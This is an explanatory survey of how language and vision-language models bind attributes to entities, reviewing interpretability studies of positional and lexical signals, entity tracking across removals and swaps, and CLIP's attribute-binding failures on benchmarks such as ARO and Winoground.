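Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its peak at i_P and a width of σ, so groups near i_P also gain some score. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the other two signals each raise the score of a single group. The width depends on the place in the list:

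σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The researchers fitted α, β, γ and the weights to the model's behaviour, letting w_lex and w_ref vary with the group they point to. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, just as it turns attention scores into attention weights.

This example uses a list of 20 groups and invented values: w_pos = 20, w_lex = 5, w_ref = 3 and σ = 2. A patch makes the positional signal point to group 10, the lexical signal to group 4 and the reflexive signal to group 16. The positional bell curve peaks at 0.1995, so group 10 scores 20 × 0.1995 = 3.99. One place away the curve's height is 0.176, so groups 9 and 11 score 3.52.

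| Group | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (lexical) | 5.04 | 46% |
| 10 (positional) | 3.99 | 16% |
| 9 and 11 | 3.52 each | 10% each |
| 8 and 12 | 2.42 each | 3% each |
| 16 (reflexive) | 3.04 | 6% |
| The other 13 groups | 1.30 or less each | 6% in total |

The model most often picks the group indicated by the lexical signal, though the groups around 10 together receive about as much probability. If all three signals point to group 10, as they would in an ordinary prompt, its score is 11.99 and its probability is 99.9%. With the positional signal alone, group 10 would get 32% and its two neighbours 20% each. In this invented case, losing the two sharp signals would turn a nearly perfect model into one that usually attaches the wrong item, often one from a neighbouring group.

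Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, then fitted the formula to part of the data and tested it on the rest. They scored the predictions by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The results below are for Gemma-2-2b on the music task, averaged over questions about the first, second and third item in a group.

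| Prediction | Similarity to the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 |
| Full formula, but with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Bell curve alone | 0.76 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.50 |
| Exact position alone | 0.44 |

The exact position does worse than a uniform guess because it gives no probability to any other group. The paper treats it as the prevailing view, which makes the contrast with the full formula's 0.95 stark. Much of that improvement comes from allowing the positional signal to be imprecise, since a blurred position alone reaches 0.76. The rest requires the lexical and reflexive signals. Removing the reflexive term lowers the similarity to 0.69 when the answer comes first in its group, and removing the lexical term lowers it to 0.75 when the answer comes last. The full formula does about as well on a second task and on Qwen2.5-7B, at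 0.92 to 0.95.

In the experiments, the lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed close to the positional one and weaker when it pointed close to the reflexive one, an interaction the formula misses because it only adds the terms. The mixture also differs from task to task. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) fits a similar mixture to the way models choose pronouns, attributes most of that behaviour to recency and stereotypes, and finds that binding adds little.

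### Does this explain why models lose material in the middle?

Language models often use information at the start or end of a long text better than information in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". It still appears in some recent tests but not others. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, models were least accurate on word-level and paragraph-level tasks when the answer was in the middle. But when they had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best when the gap was in the middle, apparently by relying on superficial cues.

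Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that binding may help explain the effect. They inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, with up to 500 tokens in each gap. In Gemma-2-2b, on the task with boxes, the mixture of signals stayed much the same even when the text became ten times longer. With still more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied slightly more on the positional signal, which was becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

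This makes the suggestion plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The experiment measured which signal the model follows when the signals conflict, not how often it answers questions about a long text wrongly. The positional signal was also weak across most of the first half of the list and stronger in the second, which isn't quite a dip in the middle.

The effect can also arise in tasks that don't require binding. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall a whole list of nouns, in any order, tended to start from the beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few were better at the most recent ones. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled both ends of the list better than the middle. Llama-3.2-1B, trained in the same way, recalled nearly everything but tended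 to start from either end.

Salvatore and colleagues attribute the advantage of early items partly to the fact that these models process text in order. The advantage also appeared in a recurrent network, which does the same, but not in T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions. It disappeared when they disrupted attention sinks, the first tokens of a text, which receive a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. None of these lists contained attributes that a model could attach to the wrong entity, so imprecise order IDs can't fully explain why middle items are harder to retrieve, though they may well contribute in texts with many similar pairs.

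### The signals inside an attention score

The patching experiments change a whole vector at the last token. They show that the signals are there, but not how attention combines them. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and we can't tell from that single number which of their features matched. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to split up the score and applies it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. In the prompts, nine objects are in nine boxes, and the model has to say which box holds a given object.

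To isolate order, they multiplied every entry of the query at the last token by every entry of the key at a box, which gives a table of products like Smolensky's. They averaged these tables over boxes whose place in the list matched that of the object in the question, then over boxes whose place did not, and took the difference:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | order matches] − E[q kᵀ | order differs]

where E stands for the average. Whatever is the same in both cases cancels out, which leaves the part of the match that is due to order. A standard decomposition of ΔC (singular value decomposition) then gives the directions in the query and the key that carry it. For the lexical signal, they compared prompts that differed only in the name of the queried object.

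In Llama-3.1-8B, nine attention heads picked the right box at least 30% of the time. In these heads, order usually took up two or three dimensions and the lexical signal nine or ten. Lee and colleagues swapped these parts of the keys between the right box and another box. Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

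Because a dot product is linear, the score of each box splits into a sum:

q·k = q_order·k + q_lexical·k + q_rest·k

The two signals add up inside a single head, which may be one reason an additive formula predicts the answers so well. Splitting the score by signal can also reveal near misses. In one example, a head gave part of its score to one wrong box because of order and part to another because of the lexical signal. The final attention weights can hide such errors. Some of the score remained unexplained, though, and the paper didn't test for the reflexive signal.

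### Newer models depend less on position

All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested apply rotary position codes in every layer. Many newer models vary the codes by layer, either using different rotary codes in different layers or leaving position codes out of some layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of patching test on 22 models, again with lists of twenty. In all 13 models that treat every layer alike, answers matched the positional signal more often than the lexical or the reflexive one. In all nine hybrid models, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the most common match was the lexical or the reflexive signal. Among answers that matched one of the three signals, 65% matched the positional signal in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% did in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

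These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small, 665-million-parameter models that other researchers had trained identically except for how they handle attention and position. One had rotary codes and full attention in every layer. In another, layers with rotary codes and attention limited to the nearest 128 tokens alternated with layers that had full attention but no position codes. On the task with boxes, the share of positional answers fell from 17.6% in the first model to 10.0% in the second. Limiting attention in half the layers while keeping rotary codes in all of them did not produce this drop.

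This is probably because the second model forms poorer order IDs. A linear probe identified an item's place in the list of twenty with 94.8% accuracy in the first model and 82.7% in the second, but identified the object bound to the box about 99% of the time in both. In the second model, the layers with position codes attend to only a small part of the list, and the layers that attend to all of it have no direct information about position. Training data can also affect how much a model relies on position, since *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) finds less positional retrieval in a model after training on images.

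Relying less on position helps with some tasks and hurts with others. When the small models had to return several values stored under one key in a long text, the model with rotary codes everywhere scored 35.0% and the hybrid scored 80.8%. When they had to pick one key out of four and return its value, the all-rotary model did better, scoring 97.0% to the hybrid's 88.2%. Each key was a string of four words, and when the keys shared two of them, the scores fell to 84.6% and 57.4% respectively. The hybrid searches mainly by word, so it has more trouble when the keys are similar.

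## When two facts share a word, or a fact changes

In the lists above, each attribute has its own word and stays with one entity throughout. Ordinary text often breaks both conditions. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" is part of two facts. In "The key is in Box A. Move the key to Box B", the first fact stops being true.

### Why a shared word is hard

Take the sentences "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." A language model can't carry the word "food" back to the earlier names, just as it can't carry "tea" back to "Tim" in "Tim loves tea". The earliest place where it can link Alice or Bob to the food is therefore the word "food" itself.

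If the model simply adds what it has read to the vector at each object, the vectors at "food" and "drinks" would both contain Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes, without recording who does what. This is the same problem as with the red square and the blue circle, but inside a single token. One binding ID per person wouldn't solve it, because both objects would receive both IDs. The model has to record at "food" that Alice prepares and Bob consumes, and at "drinks" that Bob prepares and Alice consumes.

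In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) first examined whether a single token can hold information about two entities. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. Each prompt described eight characters in four sentences apiece, and each description implied one of 15 traits, such as calm or brave. They recorded the residual stream at the period of every sentence, in layer 45 of the model's 64.

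An ordinary linear probe looks for "calm" along one fixed direction. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe allows for several. It has a set of linear classifiers, each of which reads the traits from its own directions in the residual stream, and they call each set of directions a slot. It also has a router for every character, which decides how much to rely on each slot at each position:

prediction for character e at position t = softmax( Σₖ αₑ,ₜ,ₖ · Wₖᵀhₜ )

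Here hₜ is the residual stream at position t, Wₖ holds the weights of slot k's classifier, and the α values are the router's weights, which sum to 1. The training doesn't specify what any slot is for. But for the probe to name both Alice's trait and Bob's from the same vector, the two routers have to select different slots, since the same slot would give the same answer for both.

With one slot, the probe identified the right trait 29.7% of the time, averaged over every character described so far. Guessing would give about 7%. A second slot raised accuracy to 47.0%, a third to 54.2% and a fourth to 56.3%. One slot specialised in the character being described, and the probe identified that character's trait almost perfectly. Another specialised in the character just before, for which accuracy was also high. Its accuracy was lower for characters further back, except for the first in the list.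 Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-0.6B also gained most from the second slot.

The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots had a correlation of only 0.11. The model therefore represents "this character is calm" and "the previous character was calm" in nearly unrelated directions, so one vector can hold both without mixing them up. The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters.

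### What the model uses the prior-entity slot for

Bogdan and Lindsey ran four tests, with 200 prompts each, to find out whether the model uses the trait that the probe reads from the next character's tokens. The prompts listed six characters in short sentences, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool."

In one test, the model had to identify who came after Alice in the order Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Elaine. The correct answer was Bob. A second list swapped Alice and Carol, so that David came after Alice. The researchers copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the first. Those sentences have the same words in both lists, but different characters come before them. The copying pushed the model's answer from Bob towards David. Copying the keys had more effect than copying the values, as we would expect if the model searches for the position whose prior-entity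 slot contains Alice.

In another test, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits, when none did. They steered the model by adding a chosen vector to its internal state. At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" and subtracted the one for "the previous character is tall". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite change made it less likely. They avoided patching because it would also have copied any conflict the model had already detected. Steering worked when they changed the input to the part of each layer that processes each position separately, but not when they changed the keys and values. The model therefore seems to compare the two neighbours at the second one's position as it reads.

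The other two tests asked directly whether anyone in the list is tall and what the tall character's name is. Patching Alice's tokens changed the answers. Bob's tokens also carry Alice's height, but patching them had almost no effect. The model uses the copied information about the previous character to relate neighbours, but not to look up facts about that character.

### Testing sentences with a shared object

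These results suggest that a model will struggle when two facts share a token and it has to retrieve one of them. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with 100 pairs of sentences like the one about food and drinks. Each pair had four unfinished answers, such as "Alice is the one who prepares", for a total of 400 prompts. The model had to supply the object immediately, without reasoning first. Two other wordings served as controls.

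| Wording | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared object | "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." | Most models made frequent mistakes |
| Separated | "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." | Most models were nearly perfect |
| Flipped | "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." | Much better than with a shared object |

The flipped wording also has two people and one object, but the object comes first. The model can therefore store "food, prepared" at "Alice" and "food, consumed" at "Bob", with one fact on each token.

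Guessing between the two objects gives 50% accuracy, but a model can reach 75% without storing two facts on one word. Suppose it stores only the later fact about each object, that Bob consumes food and that Alice consumes drinks. It then correctly answers both questions about consuming. It guesses on the two questions about preparing and gets one right on average, for a total of three out of four. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore don't count scores of up to 75% as success.

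Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes, and so did some older commercial models, such as GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently.

Given the controls, the most likely explanation is a problem with shared tokens, but the test didn't cover the models' internals. The shared-object wording is also less common than the other two, so unfamiliar grammar could account for part of the gap.

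We don't know how the two best models succeed. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the models might compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector, store each person and verb in a separate slot, or spread the two facts over "food" and the period after it. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the models store both facts. Each pair of sentences links both people to both objects, so a model that stored only the fact that Bob consumes food could infer that he prepares drinks. Models that can reason in writing can avoid the problem more easily by restating the sentence as two separate ones before answering.

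### Tracking objects in boxes

When a fact changes, the text still contains the old version, but the model has to give the new one. Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023) introduced what became the usual test. The prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, then lists up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects, and the model has to state what is in a box at the end. If no operation affects that box, the model can copy the answer from the opening description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore separates those cases from the ones that require tracking.

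Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) summarise the history of this ability in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*. Models with up to 175 billion parameters failed to track entities when trained only on text. GPT-3.5, which had also trained on code, was the first to succeed. Among open models, the ability appeared at 13 billion parameters with 500 billion extra tokens of code, or at 7 billion with far more code.

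*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) gave the first detailed account of the mechanism, but only for cases where nothing has moved. It identified a circuit, a small set of components that together perform a task, for finding what is in a box. The circuit tracks the position of the right entity. Models further trained on mathematics did better at the task. They used essentially the same circuit but handled the positional information better.

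Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the boxes test is hard because it resembles a computer program. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects among four places. Their 48 human participants, who had limited time to read and answer, scored 75.3% when recalling an object's final place and 79.3% when choosing between two options. On a similar choice between two continuations, Pythia reached human level with 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were almost perfect even on the most complex stories.

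These scores don't show that the models maintain an up-to-date representation of the room. In the example stories, the right answer is always the last place the text gives for an object, so a model could succeed by looking up that statement. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes retrieving earlier tokens, which attention does very well, from maintaining a state and updating it as things change.

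### Does the model keep a running record?

A model could update its record of the boxes after every operation, or it could work out the answer only when it reaches the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested these possibilities in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, using a version of the boxes task with 100 possible objects.

Their prompts ended with an unfinished statement such as "Box 1 contains the". At the final "the", they trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether each object was in the queried box, here Box 1. If the model kept a running record of all the boxes, both sets should succeed. In CodeLlama-13B, counting only objects mentioned in the prompt, the probes for all boxes stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance is about 12%. The probes for the queried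 box reached almost 90%, where chance is about 50%.

That 90% overstates how well the probes did, because most of the objects in a prompt aren't in the queried box. The probes found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they flagged were correct. When Tang and colleagues used similar probes to read a box's current contents just after an operation on it, the probes found only 29% of the objects, and 13% of the objects they flagged were correct. The model seems to bring together the information about a box only after the question names that box.

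The model appears to gather the relevant statements in parallel at that point. If it applied the operations one after another, with each layer building on the last, the contents of the box before the final operation should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Tang and colleagues looked for this in prompts that the models had answered correctly and didn't find it. Older contents were less readable than the final ones, but they were readable at about the same depth.

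There are two reasons for caution. The probes were linear, so they could miss a record stored in a more complicated form. The models also weren't good at the task, and a more capable model might keep a better record. CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes in at most 28.5% of prompts, however many operations affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B did so in between 26% and 56% of prompts in the same format, though two worked examples raised its accuracy to 91% for one operation and 57% for seven.

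### How a model removes an object

Without a running record, the model has to combine the opening description with the operations. It handles an added object much as it handles one in the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads involved in CodeLlama-13B and found that the model uses partly different heads for the two kinds of object, but these heads pass on an object's place in the order through the same directions in the residual stream.

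Removal is harder to trace, because success means a word does not appear. The researchers compared each object's score as the next word with and without a sentence that removed something. Adding that sentence raised the scores of most objects in the prompt, probably because it made a list of objects look more relevant. The removed object's score rose less, so it fell behind the others. Surprisingly, this also happened, though more weakly, when the removal concerned a different box from the one in the question.

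Tang and colleagues concluded that the model marks the object as removed, without tying the mark to a particular box. Probes could read this "remove tag" at the object's name and at the box number in the removal sentence. When the researchers erased the tag at the object's name, the model listed the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect. Moving an object gives it the same tag and also binds it to its new box.

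This shortcut is harmless in the standard test because each object exists only once, so a hat removed from Box 3 is not in any other box. To expose the shortcut, Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of prompt, with 300 examples of each, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
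| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

If Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, removing the one in Box 0 can make the model omit the one in Box 3. This is a misbinding, because the model attaches the change to the wrong entity. The larger model makes this error less often and almost always answers correctly when an object returns, so the shortcut matters less in some models than in others.

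Erasing the tag brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which supports the explanation. It worked in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures with returning objects. In those cases, the model also has to detect that the object was put back after it was removed, and erasing the tag doesn't provide information about that order.

### Following a swap

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied an operation that doesn't name the objects. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then has an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, followed by a question about what is in Box R.

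If the model updated its record at the swap, it would rebind the sock to Box R and the rabbit to Box S. Oh and Demberg's alternative is that it leaves the original bindings alone and redirects the search when the question comes. Suppose the three pairs have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2. A swap between pairs i and j then changes which ID the model looks for:

ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

A question about Box R starts with ID 0. The swap changes this ID to 1, and the model retrieves the object with ID 1, which is the sock. The IDs on the rabbit and the sock never change.

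Oh and Demberg tested four models from the Gemma and Llama families, with between 3 and 12 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, patching showed that information about the sock travels directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated version of Box R. Information about the boxes travels through the swap sentence and the question. Patching the period after the swap, where an updated record should already exist, affected only questions about one box. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect on questions about all three. By the end of the swap sentence, the model has some information about the swap but not a complete new arrangement.

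They then searched for the attention heads responsible, and describe a chain of five groups:

1. One group links the other box in the swap to its place in the original list.
2. A second passes this information on through the swap sentence.
3. A third uses it to update which place the model should look at.
4. A fourth turns that place into an address for the search.
5. A fifth attends to the object at that address and raises its score.

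In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the model's 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing. None of the 38 came from the first group, perhaps because the vectors already contain that link when the swap begins. In the other three models, between 4% and 11% of the heads recovered most or all of the full model's accuracy.

The fourth group was the clearest sign of redirected search, because its heads attend to a position rather than a particular object. Oh and Demberg took the group's attention pattern from a prompt where the answer was the first object in the list and copied it into the prompt about the sock. The score of "rabbit", the first object in the sock prompt, rose by 6.79. When the copied pattern came from a prompt with different objects but the same order, the score of that prompt's answer rose by only 0.26.

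It is less clear that they find that place by matching binding IDs. If they do, changing the ID in the query or the IDs in the keys should send attention to the wrong pair, and changing both together should leave it on the right pair. The table shows how often attention moved from the right pair to the wrong one.

| Change | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
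| Random vector | 6% | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| ID in the query | 47% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| IDs in the keys | 31% | 14% | 30% | 36% |
| Both | 12% | 8% | 34% | 27% |

Only Gemma-2-9B clearly fits the prediction. In the Llama models, changing the keys has an effect but changing the query does almost nothing, and the two changes don't cancel each other out when made together. In Gemma-3-12B, every effect is close to that of a random vector. The evidence that models redirect the search when asked is stronger than the evidence for how the heads match the new target.

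### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies conclude that the models recompute the answer when asked instead of updating a stored state of all the boxes. Oh and Demberg note this agreement. In both accounts, the original statements remain in place, and later sentences leave information that changes how the model uses those statements.

That information differs between the two operations. A removal marks an object, largely regardless of its box, while a swap redirects the search from one box to another. The difference probably comes from how the tasks are worded. "Remove the jar from Box 2" names the jar, so the model can mark it immediately, whereas "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names no object, so the model has to use the boxes to find one. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in every operation reduces the need for models to follow the changes step by step.

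The studies' findings about order also seem to conflict, but they are compatible. Tang and colleagues found no sign that models apply operations one at a time across layers. Oh and Demberg describe a chain in which each group of heads depends on the one before, but the chain's steps make up a single lookup and don't require the model to work out the contents of a box after each operation. Oh and Demberg used one swap in their main experiments. They got similar results when they repeated the patching with five boxes and an additional, distracting swap, but they didn't trace how a model combines several swaps that affect the same answer.

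Recomputing a box's contents takes more work when the text combines swaps. If a text puts a new value in a box ten times, the model needs only the last statement, but the result of a swap depends on earlier swaps. Suppose the text swaps the contents of R and S, then those of S and T, and asks what is in T. Box T now has what S had before the second swap, which is what R had before the first, the rabbit. A model that keeps no running record has to trace the object back through every relevant swap within a fixed number of layers. Writing out the contents after each step avoids this, because the model can then look up the latest version.

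Recent commercial models show this difference. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on texts with up to 64,000 changes to a few variables. The models did well when each change stated the variable's new value. When the changes were swaps, or depended on a variable's previous value, as in "add 5 to x", accuracy fell to chance once the texts reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Few real documents contain so many dependent changes, and the test didn't examine the models' internals.

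The same benchmark offers some evidence that the architecture is part of the cause. Small transformers trained from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes didn't fully learn the sequences with swaps, even at those lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates a running state at each token, learned them perfectly at those lengths when trained the same way, and one version also worked on sequences about ten times longer.

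## Attribute swaps in vision-language models

Vision-language models can attach attributes to the wrong objects in a picture, as language models do with entities in text. Given an image of a red square and a blue circle, a model may report a blue square and a red circle. Models that score captions make the equivalent mistake when they rate "a blue square and a red circle" as highly as the correct caption. Models can also mix up features between larger parts of an image. Huang and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model, asked to describe one cell in a grid of patterns, answered "a triangle with an X inside", which combined elements of that cell and its neighbour.

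### Matching captions without binding

Much of the research concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP has two separate encoders, one that turns an image into a single vector and one that does the same for a text. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well the image and text match.

CLIP learns from batches of matching pairs. For each image i, training raises the score of its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch, by minimising

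loss for image i = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the match between image i and caption j, and τ sets how much small differences count. Suppose one image shows a red square and a blue circle, and the other captions in the batch describe dogs, beaches and bicycles. A bare list of features is enough to pick the right caption. Binding helps only if the batch also contains "a blue square and a red circle". A model that only lists features would then score both captions equally, so it could give the right one a probability of at most 1/2, and its loss could not fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Without such near misses in the batch, nothing in the loss penalises a model that ignores the pairing.

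Retrieval tests, the usual evaluation, have the same gap. In these tests, a model has to pick an image's caption out of a large collection. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of every caption, or cut every image into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most of the models they tested lost little accuracy. A model can therefore do well on these tests with only a "bag of words", a list that ignores order.

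### Tests built from swaps

To test binding directly, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. In each of the attribute test's 28,748 cases, a model chooses between two captions for a photo. One caption might describe a crouched cat and an open door, and the other an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP scored 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. BLIP and X-VLM, two other models of the time, scored 88% and 87%, so not all models that match images with text shared the weakness.

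However, those high scores may be partly due to the captions' wording, because a model can reject an absurd caption, such as one describing a crouching door, without using the image. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) raises this objection to several such benchmarks. Its own test uses coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, for which every combination is equally plausible. With one object in the image, CLIP picked the right label out of five 92% of the time on the main set of test combinations.

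With two objects, CLIP's accuracy on the same combinations fell to 31%. If the image shows a red cube and a yellow sphere, the options might be "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two labels with a feature that isn't in the image. Guessing among all five would give 20%, while guessing among the three whose features are all in the image would give 33%. CLIP's score is therefore about what we would expect from a model that recognises the features but guesses how they are paired.

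Further training on this task didn't fix the problem. CLIP's accuracy rose to 87% on the combinations it trained on but fell to 0.25% on new ones. In almost all its errors on new combinations, only the colour or the shape was wrong. It probably picked the swapped labels because most of them had been correct answers during training.

*Winoground* (2022) uses photos and drawings, with pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order. The benchmark has 400 sets of two images and two captions, according to *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023). A model earns the text score for a set if it picks the right caption for both images, the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both. Random scoring would earn these 25%, 25% and 17% of the time. In the subset where the two images come from the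 same series, people had a group score of 91% and CLIP had 0%. In the "symbolic" subset, people scored 93% and CLIP 3.6%. Both subsets are small, and CLIP's 3.6% is one set out of 28.

Winoground scores also depend on abilities other than binding, so a model could bind every attribute correctly and still fail some examples. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a later analysis of the benchmark, which found that 19.5% of its examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

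### Crowded scenes and shared features

CLIP only scores how well an image and a text match. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) studied models that describe images in words: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. For some tasks, they also tested four image generators, including DALL-E 3. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

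The first test was visual search, which Treisman and Gelade had used with people. Each image had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of the images also contained a target. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among red circles, and all four models were perfect regardless of the number of distractors. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither its color nor its shape was unique. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. Three-dimensional spheres and cubes produced the same pattern. Crowding alone can't explain the errors, because adding distractors didn't reduce accuracy in the easy version.

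In the next task, the models had to list every object in images of 8 to 15 objects. The images varied in feature overlap, the degree to which objects share colours or shapes. Campbell and colleagues measured overlap by counting feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X that isn't there. Errors rose with both the number of objects and the number of triplets. Image generators showed the same trend when drawing scenes from descriptions. The chat models also counted less accurately when objects looked alike.

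Finally, the models solved visual analogies by choosing which of two pairs of objects had the same relations as a given pair, such as same shape but different colour. The researchers showed either all the pairs in one image or each pair in its own image.

| Model | Analogy, one image | Analogy, separate images | All features correct, one image | All features correct, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
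| GPT-4v | 91% | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Separating the pairs helped GPT-4v both read the features and solve the analogies, as we would expect if objects in the same image interfere with one another. Gemini, by contrast, read all the features correctly from a single image but solved only 56% of the analogies (guessing gives 50%), so its difficulty must have been mainly with the reasoning.

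Campbell and colleagues compare these results with human vision under time pressure. Given enough time, people check the objects one by one and rarely fail. When they have to answer quickly, their accuracy on the hard kind of search falls as the number of objects grows, and they sometimes report illusory conjunctions. The human results come from earlier experiments that didn't use these images. The prompts also told the models to describe each shape before answering, which is not quite like a brief glance. The errors follow a similar pattern, but they could have different causes in people and in models.

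### Does binding fail because features share a code?

Campbell and colleagues explain the errors with an argument in four steps:

1. A model that uses the same code for red in every object can apply what it learns about red squares to red triangles.
2. If it represents several objects at once, their shared codes overlap, and it needs some further mechanism to record which features belong together.
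3. Without a reliable mechanism, more objects and more shared features create more opportunities for wrong pairs.
4. People avoid this interference by attending to one object at a time, which the models don't do well.

They conclude from this that binding errors are evidence that models have learned shared codes, because a model with a separate code for each combination of features would have nothing to mix up. They also predict that training a model on scenes with many objects would reduce its errors only by replacing the shared codes with separate ones, which would make it worse at generalising.

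The drop in accuracy from the easy search to the hard one is weaker evidence of binding errors than it looks. The easy search requires only colour, while the hard search requires both colour and shape, so accuracy could fall because the model can't make out small letters in a crowd, even if it never attaches a colour to the wrong letter. Triplets are also a rough measure of the risk. If we add a yellow X to the three objects above, the scene has four triplets instead of one, but every possible recombination of its features is now an object in the scene.

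The errors aren't secure evidence of shared codes either, because a model could also confuse two separate but similar codes. But Haputhanthri and colleagues found independent evidence of shared codes in one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by comparing its internal vectors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is newer than the models in this study, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect.

The prediction about training is the most doubtful part. Smolensky's tensor products show that a system can bind features and still reuse their codes, by multiplying those codes together. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained small CLIP-like models from scratch on symbolic descriptions of scenes instead of images. With 400 possible objects, the models needed about half of them in training to recognise the rest reliably. The successful models learned to bind without giving up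 generalisation, and products of feature vectors predicted their internal codes well. Larger models also have some machinery for binding, since Assouel and colleagues trace errors in vision-language models to failures in an internal index of locations. This mechanism seems to be unreliable in crowded scenes rather than missing.

### Where the pairing is lost

A caption-matching model could lose the pairing between attributes and objects when it encodes the image, compresses it into one vector, or compares that vector with the text. For CLIP and simple scenes, most of the evidence suggests that the loss happens during the comparison.

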